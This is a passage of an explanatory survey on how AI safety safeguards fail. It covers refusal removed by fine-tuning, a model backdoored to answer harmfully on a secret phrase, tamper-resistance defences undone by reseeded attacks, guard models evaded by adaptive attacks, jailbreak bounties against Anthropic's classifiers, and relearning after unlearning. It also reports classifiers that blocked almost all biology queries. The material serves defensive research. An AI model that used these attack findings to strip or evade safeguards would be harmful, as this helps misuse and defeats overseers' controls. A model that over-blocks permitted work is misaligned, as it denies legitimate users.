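Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute the fragility to refusal training mainly affecting the start of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the first token's probability. The later tokens' probabilities may stay close to 1, in which case the model will complete the harmful answer once it has begun.

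As evidence, they report that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening makes even a model without refusal training look safe. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". They also found that the trained and base models differed far more over the first few tokens of harmful answers than over later ones. This fits the finding in the previous section that models seldom refuse once a harmful answer is under way.

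The same account explains why fine-tuning works so fast. A refusal-trained model gives the opening of a compliant answer a very low probability, so −log p and the resulting parameter update are large there. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

If the account is right, protecting the first few tokens during fine-tuning should preserve refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this with a training objective that penalises large changes to the first five tokens. When Llama was fine-tuned on harmful data, the objective reduced the attack success rate from 88.9% under standard fine-tuning to 4.6%. When it was fine-tuned on dialogue summaries, the rate fell from 23.4% to 3.2%. The model learned to summarise nearly as well as with standard fine-tuning, but its accuracy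 in mathematics was about four points lower. A company that runs the training for its customers could adopt this objective, but someone who has the parameters and wants to remove refusal could use standard fine-tuning instead.

They also tried to make refusal deeper by training Llama on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When they forced the model to begin with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully about 3 to 5% of the time, compared with 42 to 57% before. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened its refusals less, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove them. The change clearly improved the safeguard's robustness to accidents but did much less for its robustness to adversaries.

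Later research has kept the general idea. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses harmful continuations well past the opening of a response. Between tokens 20 and 100, it suppresses them 2.7 times as much as a standard method does. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the network that links harmful requests to refusals. If so, the damage should be repairable, and *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing it by copying the internal direction associated with refusal from the original model into the fine-tuned one.

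### Screening by fine-tuning services

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can inspect the customers' data first. In 2023 this worked badly even on openly harmful data. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 harmful requests used by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, and 21 of the answers. OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data stopped none of them. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100, so better screening was possible. But neither GPT-4 nor any other tool the researchers tried flagged the identity-changing examples.

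Mixing refusals into a customer's data helped more. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding 1,000 to Alpaca cut it from 31.8% to 22.1%. Neither mixture restored the original level of refusal.

The company can also test the model after training, but the test can miss harmful behavior that only certain requests trigger. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained a model to give harmful answers only when a request contained a secret phrase. The model answered harmfully to 4.2% of the test requests without the phrase and 63.3% of the same requests with it. An auditor using a fixed list of requests without the phrase would have measured only the 4.2% rate.

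Newer attacks have made the problem with screening worse. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples without harmful content reduced the safety scores of open models by over 60% on average, and that the method also weakened closed models. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data did not do this, so the damage came from how the attacker had prepared the examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites two further attacks that use innocuous-looking data, one of which, NOICE, also gets past defences that act only on the first tokens of a reply. The five-token objective above may also be vulnerable, because its low attack success rates were measured on three earlier attacks, and a customer who knew about it could target later tokens.

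### Training a model to resist tampering

None of these measures applies once the parameters are public. The safeguard then has to be in the model itself and survive any later training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build such a safeguard with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

TAR rehearses the attack. In each round, the developers start from the current parameters θ, fine-tune on harmful data for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measure how much of the safeguard is left at points along the way. They then adjust θ so that the same attack would have done less damage, with a second term to preserve the model's general abilities. In symbols, they minimise

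λ₁ × E[ safety loss of attack(θ) ] + λ₂ × ability loss of θ,

where the average E runs over a chosen set of training attacks and the two λs set the balance between the terms.

They built two versions, and the one for refusal had modest results. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the model's score in a test of conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3. The other version, which got most of the attention, was meant to keep a model from answering questions about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, its accuracy on multiple-choice biosecurity questions averaged 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. They claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in the first release of the paper,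 but only hundreds in the revised one.

TAR also passed a test for accidental loss of its protection. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on economics texts, which raised its economics accuracy by 5 points and its biosecurity accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

### Different seeds, different results

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025, first circulated in 2024) reran the tests of TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful answers look like random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

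Qi, Wei and colleagues tested RepNoise with the original model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples, which the original code always presented in the same order. They ran each attack five times, using a different random seed for the shuffling each time. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs was about as harmful as the same attack on a model with no defence.

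TAR failed in a similar way. The TAR paper reported that three of its attacks recovered little or only part of the model's biosecurity accuracy. Those results fell within the range of five new runs of each attack, but the best run of each exceeded 60% accuracy, close to that of the undefended model. Switching to a widely used training program made the attacks more reliable, as did a gentler learning-rate schedule.

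Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the effect of data order and traced it to a software library that had overridden their choice of seeds, so their tests had used only data orders that were also used to train TAR. After correcting the error, they found that TAR held fairly consistently for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks and became unpredictable after that. The three repeated attacks ran for 1,000 steps, so the two teams disagree less than it might seem.

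A safeguard can depend on the order of the fine-tuning examples because each step starts from the parameters that the last step produced, so a different order takes the model through different parameters. TAR trains a model to resist the attacks that its developers simulated during training, and one of their own experiments shows how narrow that resistance can be. Against a two-stage attack that they had not simulated, biosecurity accuracy rose to 58.7%. After they added a short version of the attack to the training, it rose only to 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, but it is also evidence that an attack nobody thought of may work.

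Qi, Wei and colleagues found a second reason in the training curves. In the runs that TAR had withstood, very large adjustments in the first few steps seem to have disrupted the training. The gentler schedule avoided them, and the knowledge came back. TAR may therefore have blocked one way of training without removing the knowledge, much as the early image defences in the first section blocked the usual attack but left the errors in place.

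Attackers also benefit from chance because they can repeat a run and keep the best result, an advantage that averages hide. The first TAR paper summarised 28 attacks by their mean, but 20 of them were variants of fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters, and both teams found that LoRA largely defeated the defence.

Variation between random seeds remains a problem when comparing defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) attacked RepNoise with three seeds and got harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9. A rival defence, BECON, scored between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise would have looked better than BECON if only the first seed had been used, but worse with either of the other two.

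### Open-weight models in 2026

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, separates accidental from deliberate tampering. It tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Two of the nine simulated accidents by fine-tuning on harmless data. For each model and method, it tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, an attack can seem to succeed by producing a model that agrees to everything but knows very little.

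Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, and every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that made it most harmful. In a smaller trial, the larger model was no safer: Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The TAR defense lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test even before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

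A defence called CRL helped after harmless fine-tuning but not after malicious fine-tuning. After harmless fine-tuning, the model with CRL scored 0.26 and the undefended one 0.35. After malicious fine-tuning, both scored 0.85. Hossain and colleagues kept the worst of 40 settings even for harmless data, so a typical customer would probably lose less refusal training than the first two scores indicate.

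Some defences resist a weaker attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a tuned version of the defence Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version they tuned this way got below 0.82. More steps are also cheap to run: a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps on a fairly small model cost about $200, which would put the 500 steps that TAR withstands at about $10. According to the post, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

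An attacker may not need fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two simpler methods raised attack success rates against such defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

### The value of surviving ordinary customization

A determined person can remove defences like CRL. Qi, Wei and colleagues, who did much to expose the weakness of such defences, argue that a safeguard can still be useful if all it does is make harmless fine-tuning less likely to break refusal, as long as its developers claim no more than that. They compare it to a burglary rating for safes, which certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

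The reply is convincing where the danger comes from people who mean no harm. Qi, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor and trusts it to keep refusing. Neither the school nor its pupils are trying to remove the refusals, so a defence that survives the tutoring data protects them fully against this failure. The defence still needs testing on the data customers will actually use. TAR survived training on economics texts, but Qi, Wei and colleagues largely restored the model's biosecurity accuracy by training on text that the defence was supposed to leave alone, which a biologist might also do by accident.

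The reply is much weaker for the most serious misuse of open-weight models. One person who strips the safeguard can pass the altered model on to others, who then need no skill or money, so protecting thousands of careful users does not reduce that risk much. A company that keeps its parameters private is in a better position, because a customer who breaks the safeguard can only use a copy that the company runs and can shut down.

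## Output monitors: classifiers that screen what a model writes

A company that keeps its model's parameters private can run a second model alongside it as an output monitor. The monitor scores an answer while the main model is still writing it and can cut it off partway. This can block a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has got past the main model's refusal training. Many developers also screen users' requests this way. Several publish small classifiers, called guard models, that anyone can use to check requests or answers.

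A monitor can err by blocking a harmless exchange (a false alarm) or by letting a harmful one through (a miss). Both errors happen in ordinary use, but an attacker tries only to cause misses.

### Scores and thresholds

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built one such monitor. They took a language model and added a layer that turns its internal state after each token into a number, z. A standard function σ converts z into a value between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, given the part written so far. The monitor stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold τ, so it flags the answer if

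max σ(zₜ) over all tokens t > τ.

Because the classifier uses the maximum token score, a single stray high score among thousands of harmless tokens can cause a false alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that reduces this problem by averaging z over 16 neighbouring tokens during training. Harmful and harmless answers can also begin identically, and simple training would push the score of a shared opening towards one half. The later version's training therefore gives the most weight to tokens whose score is already high.

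Raising the threshold τ reduces false alarms but increases misses. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most attacks in a test collection while keeping false alarms within fixed limits. Under one limit, refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* how much the accuracy of their detector, LADE, depends on its threshold. LADE compares the main model's first-token probabilities for a request with those for a reference set of harmful requests, and flags the request if they are close enough. Average accuracy was 96.6% when the cutoff covered 90% of the reference set. Widening the cutoff to cover 99% made LADE flag more requests of every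 kind, and accuracy fell to 77.7%. Narrowing it to cover 85% gave an accuracy of 93.3%.

Developers can set a monitor's threshold using only the attacks they already have. If someone later finds a way to lower the scores of harmful answers, the monitor misses more of them, but its false alarm rate stays the same.

### Why most flagged exchanges are harmless

Harmful requests are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many more flags than the harmful requests do. If a share π of exchanges is harmful, and the monitor flags a share d of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones, then

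share of flagged exchanges that are harmful = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 1 flagged exchange in 54 would be harmful.

Perfect detection would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 1 in 51, while cutting false alarms to 0.05% would raise it to about 1 in 6. This is one reason developers work so hard to reduce false alarms. A company that closed an account after every flag would mostly close innocent people's accounts.

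The same arithmetic shows that the number of flags is a poor indicator of attacks. If attackers learned to evade the monitor so well that it detected 5% of harmful requests instead of 95%, the total would fall from about 5,095 flags per million to 5,005, a drop the company would hardly notice.

### Ten guard models on published and unseen prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten published guard models on 1,445 prompts. The models classified requests, not answers. About 1,300 of the prompts came from public collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Those 145 often present a harmful aim as ordinary business or research. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The paper does not report the last model's accuracy separately for published and unseen prompts.

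| Guard model | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts caught | Accuracy on published prompts | Accuracy on unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2 | 82.0 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 91.8 | 78.0 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 88.0 | 77.1 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 94.3 | 44.9 | 66.2 | 27.6 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 89.8 | 44.8 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.1 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 51.0 |
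| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 65.7 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 95.9 | 32.2 | 57.5 | 29.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.3 | 21.8 | 51.1 | 24.8 |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | 99.4 | 4.5 | – | – |

Every model with results on both published and unseen prompts did worse on the unseen ones. Qwen3Guard, which did best on the published prompts, dropped the most, by 57 points. Young suggests that the published prompts may have been in the models' training data.

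Part of the drop comes from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the unseen set. By the study's totals, about 500 of the 1,300 published prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 unseen ones were. A guard that approved everything would therefore score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second, a drop of more than 30 points without any memorization.

The totals also give a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each model caught in each set. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the published prompts and between 29% and 36% of the unseen ones, so it did perform worse on unseen prompts. WildGuard fell from about 85% to around 40%. Llama Guard 3 8B did poorly on both sets, catching about 21% of the published prompts and between 19% and 27% of the unseen ones, so its performance may not have dropped.

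Memorization would explain the large drops, but so would harder prompts. Young wrote the new prompts in a style expected to get past the guards. One example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), which plenty of employees could ask innocently. New prompts written in the old, blunt style would test memorization more fairly. Young accepts that the study can't prove the models had seen the tests, and puts the margin of error on the 145 prompts at about 8 points.

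In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) found that one version of a small detector made by their own company did worse on a public benchmark than on items the company had generated. Its F1 score was 0.87 on 50 of the company's items and 0.67 on 200 items from the benchmark. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught. Half of the benchmark is harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would also have scored 0.67.

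Young's study also tests accidental robustness. A guard model receives each prompt inside a template of instructions, which operators may word differently. Across seven templates, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A guard can thus be steady across templates and still miss most harmful requests written in an unfamiliar style.

Two models sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict, Nemotron Safety 8B 13.6% of the time and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B 11.1% of the time. Young attributes this to their origins as chat models. Operators have to decide how to handle a missing verdict, since a system that treats it as approval would let these requests through.

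### An attacker who can read the guard's score

All of Young's prompts were fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues compared LADE and four guard models under a generic attack and an adaptive one. Both attacks use GCG, a gradient-based method, to make the main model begin a harmful answer. The adaptive attack also tunes GCG's suffix to lower the harm score from the detector being tested or, for LADE, to move the request outside its cutoff.

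The attacker had white-box access to the main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and to each detector. For each of 50 harmful prompts, the attacker could use up to 200 steps, with 128 candidates per step. The table shows the share of prompts that each detector still classified as harmful.

| Detector | Generic attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.613 | 0.000 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.917 | 0.000 |
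| Llama Guard 3 | 1.000 | 0.020 |
| WildGuard | 0.997 | 0.220 |
| LADE | 1.000 | 0.480 |

The two columns probably don't rest on the same prompts. Accuracy on 50 prompts must be a multiple of 0.02, and 0.613, 0.917 and 0.997 are not. These three figures come from a broader comparison in the same paper and are consistent with a set of 300 prompts, which would be 50 for each of the paper's six main models. The adaptive figures are consistent with 50 prompts. Llama Guard 4's fall from 0.917 to 0.000 is therefore not an exact before-and-after measurement, but this hardly matters because the second figure is zero. If the 50 prompts were a random sample, a true detection rate above about 6% would be unlikely.

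The table doesn't show how many of the missed prompts led the main model to give a harmful answer, and a separate check on the answers might have caught some of them. Attackers can realistically get white-box access to these guards, because anyone can download them, but not to a monitor that a company keeps on its own servers.

Lee and colleagues designed LADE, so its lead also deserves some caution. Under a stronger version of the adaptive attack, its accuracy fell to 0.240. When they added examples of requests that had evaded LADE to its reference set, accuracy under the stronger attack rose to 0.480. In a separate test, the same kind of addition raised detection of one older attack from 42% to 93.5%, but it also raised false alarms from 2.2% to 5.4%.

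### Constitutional Classifiers against paid attackers

Anthropic tested its private monitor by paying people to attack it. The first version had two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. It allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for every category. The developers expanded this set by translating the examples, rewording them, and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added attacks generated by another model, included harmless text to limit false alarms, and trained the classifiers on the whole collection. When a new danger appears, they can change the constitution and generate new data.

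Anthropic invited 405 people to the bounty, and about 183 took an active part. They knew the system's general design but could only send it requests and read the replies. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of an average answer from an unguarded model. The top prize was $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and on that basis the paper gives the more cautious figure of "over 3,000 hours".

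None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at that level. Nine contained answers to more than six. No report matched the full detail of an unguarded model on more than five questions.

This is a narrower result than it may seem. A universal jailbreak has to work as one attack on every question, so the maximum in the adversarial failure rate moves outside the average:

max E[ F(x, a) ] over all a in A(b), with x from D.

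That quantity can never exceed the adversarial failure rate, and here it was much lower. The most resistant of the ten questions received a half-detailed answer in four reports, and the easiest in more than 30, so somebody got such an answer to every question. However, Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers scored well through length or harmless rephrasing, and would have been less useful than their scores imply.

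They concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The 60% comes from their most successful participant, and they offer this kind of model only as an illustration. Someone with a universal jailbreak can use it on every step, so the chances would no longer be independent.

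The bounty also exposed an ordinary software bug that a better classifier would not have fixed. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the system had been sending up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

The tested system was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The often-quoted figures of 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computation come from a later version with a constitution about chemical weapons. The refusal figure is based on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. In automated tests of this later version, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without classifiers and under 5% succeeded with them. These tests used a fixed set of attacks, although some were new to the classifiers and some targeted systems of this type.

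In February 2025, Anthropic also let the public attack a more usable version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company post, reports that the trial used eight questions about chemical weapons and that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

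Anthropic says the trial helped attackers in two ways. They could check every answer with the automated grader, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out, and the company left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Both points are fair, but the trial still showed that a few hundred people could do in a week what participants in the earlier bounty had not done in two months. The systems and questions differed, so the trial doesn't prove the earlier result wrong, but that result did not carry over to a version people could use.

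### The 2026 design

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, describe two weaknesses that further testing revealed. Some attacks scattered a request through a longer text so that the input classifier missed it. Others disguised the answer, sometimes so well that only someone who had also read the request could understand it. Such attacks can make the model less capable: in one test on science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. An attacker who gets past the monitor may therefore receive worse answers, though the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

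The remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. It needed about 50% more computation than the old pair, so the developers put a classifier that used less computation in front of it and passed on only the roughly 10% of exchanges that looked suspicious. In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a simple weighted sum of the main model's internal values, which takes almost no computation. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's. Their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, so the combination catches attacks that either one would miss.

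The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Compute is relative to the first system.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
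| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large. According to Anthropic, the final system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run a model. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

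The evidence on robustness is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues call the last system the most robust because it had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but that rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 queries. At the first system's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if discoveries were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The comparison is also uneven because Anthropic changed the guarded model, half the questions and the prizes between rounds, raising the top prize to $35,000.

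### How much an unsuccessful bounty proves

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, withstood a bounty of more than 1,000 hours. The public trial of 2025 produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at random at that rate, they would have a 76% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours, 63% in 1,736 hours, and 28% in the 4,720 hours of the first bounty. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but these bounties were clearly too short to rule out that the systems were as easy to break as the one in the trial.

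Bounty results also depend on who takes part. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. SecurityWeek also reported that, shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker known for jailbreaks claimed to have got past its safeguards.

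A bounty can therefore support a claim such as "these people, with this access and these prizes, found no universal jailbreak in this many hours". That is a stronger claim than Young's fixed prompts could support, because the participants adapted to the system. Lee and colleagues' attack proves that the guard models fail against a white-box attacker, since a single success is enough to prove this. It doesn't show how the models would do against someone without that access.

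Developers also lack a common way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale with four parts: how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how broad that gain is, how easily someone can weaponize the jailbreak, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic also announced a new bounty programme for cyberattack-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

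### Fable 5 and the cost of caution

When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model. A false alarm gives the user a lower-quality answer instead of none, so Anthropic could accept many more false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, retrained the classifier, and reduced switches to the less capable model by about 85%. The new version still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

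The post gives no figures for misses or for attacks on the new classifier. Anthropic says only that it verified the classifier would still generally respond to dangerous material. A developer can reduce false alarms by training a better classifier or by raising the threshold, and the two have very different effects on misses. Anthropic says this classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from risky ones. That may well be true, but the 85% figure could result from either method. Anthropic made the opposite trade with its cybersecurity classifier that summer, accepting a new version that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

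Even a classifier that interpreted the text perfectly would make some errors. Growing a dangerous pathogen can be a step towards a vaccine or a weapon, and a hired security tester uses many of the same techniques as a criminal. Anthropic writes that legitimate and criminal cybersecurity work differ in who is doing it and under what authorization. A classifier that has only the conversation can't check either, so any threshold will block some legitimate specialists or let the model help some attackers. Fable 5 blocks both groups for now, and Anthropic has started a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some of its models with looser biology safeguards.

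## Unlearning: later training that restores knowledge by accident or by design

An output monitor can block a dangerous answer, but the knowledge behind it stays in the model. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge, so that jailbreaks can't extract it and publishing the model doesn't release it. Researchers also study unlearning as a way to remove private or copyrighted text, partly because European privacy law lets people demand that their data be erased.

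Most methods start from two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, and the retain set stands for what it should keep. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

forget loss(θ) + λ × retain loss(θ),

where the forget loss is high if the model still handles the forget set normally, the retain loss is high if the model has got worse at other things, and λ sets the balance.

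Unlearning should ideally produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Developers could get such a model by retraining from scratch without those texts, but that is far too expensive to do for every removal. A model that never saw the texts is still the right comparison. Anyone could teach it dangerous biology with enough training on the subject, so no unlearning method can make knowledge impossible to restore. The return of knowledge after further training is called relearning. Unlearning has failed if relearning is faster, or takes less material, than teaching the same knowledge to a model that never had it.

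### How RMU and NPO work

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal state. Its forget loss is

E[ ‖M(x) − c·u‖² ], with x from the forget set,

where M(x) is the activity of a chosen middle layer when the model reads text x, u is a random vector, and c is a constant that sets the vector's length. Training pushes the layer towards the same meaningless pattern whenever the text is about the forbidden subject. The later layers depend on that layer for information, so the model's answer comes out as nonsense. The retain loss limits changes on other text.

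Negative preference optimization (NPO) acts on the output instead. It compares the probability that the model gives to a forget-set text with the probability that the original model gave it. If r is the first divided by the second, the forget loss is

E[ −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) ] = E[ (2/β) log(1 + r^β) ],

where σ is the same squashing function that the monitors in the previous section use, and β is a constant. The slope of this loss with respect to log r is 2r^β / (1 + r^β). It equals 1 at the start, when r = 1, and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes less likely. An older method, gradient ascent, pushes with a constant slope of 1 and often wrecks the model. NPO's push does fade, but slowly if β is small. With β = 0.1, it is still at 18% of its initial strength once a text has become ten billion times less likely. That is less drastic than it sounds, since for a text of 100 tokens it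 means cutting each token's probability by about a fifth.

### Twelve methods and two kinds of further training

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first circulated in October 2025) provides the broadest comparison, covering twelve methods in three families. One family, which includes NPO, pushes the model's output away from the original model's. Another, which includes RMU, disrupts internal states. The third trains the model to decline questions about the subject being unlearned. Fan and colleagues applied each method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 125 steps, using texts on biosecurity as the forget set. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%.

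They then trained the unlearned models further under two regimes. Out-of-domain fine-tuning used 250 steps of 32 examples each, on school mathematics, film-review sentiment, or whether one sentence follows from another. In-domain relearning used 100 steps of four examples each from the forget set. Relearning generally restored more knowledge, even though it used only 400 examples rather than 8,000. Fan and colleagues compare the two regimes to out-of-distribution and adversarial robustness, and argue that developers need to test both.

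Among methods without special protection, the NPO family generally held up better against relearning, but RMU could do better than NPO after unrelated fine-tuning. The clearest figures come from a smaller test on another model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the share of WMDP questions it answered correctly, so lower is better.

| State of the model | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 0.36 | 0.32 |
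| Then fine-tuned on school mathematics | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Then fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Then fine-tuned on film reviews | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Then retrained on the forget set | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Then compressed | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The results in this table support choosing RMU if the concern is customers' ordinary fine-tuning, and weakly support choosing NPO if it is deliberate relearning. With NPO, training on the unrelated sentence pairs restored as much knowledge as training on the dangerous texts, so unrelated training is not always the milder test.

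Fan and colleagues also attacked the Llama models with a jailbreak prefix, an optimised string placed before the question. The results were closer to those for relearning than to those for unrelated fine-tuning. The NPO family again did better than the RMU family, but Fan and colleagues suggest this may be because the NPO family's models had become so bad at writing.

Multiple-choice scores don't show this damage. When Fan and colleagues let the Llama models answer in their own words, the original gave the correct content 70% of the time, the RMU version 16% and the NPO version 2%. But the NPO version's answers could be gibberish, such as one that kept repeating "@nate". On a standard test of school mathematics, Qwen solved none of the problems after NPO and 90% after RMU. A model that can't answer anything will pass any test of forgetting. The general damage may also explain NPO's poor results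 after unrelated fine-tuning, since training on any sensible text could repair it and bring the biology back too.

Methods designed for robustness mostly improved on all three tests. These methods included TAR (the tamper-resistance method from the section on fine-tuning) and a version of NPO discussed below. A version of RMU trained against disturbances of its internal state did not improve consistently.

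The relearning test may understate what an attacker could recover, because it uses only one learning rate and one number of steps, and an attacker could try many. It also can't distinguish knowledge the model still had from knowledge it learned from the 400 examples, because there is no Llama 3 trained without the biology texts to compare it with.

### Similar sentences about different subjects

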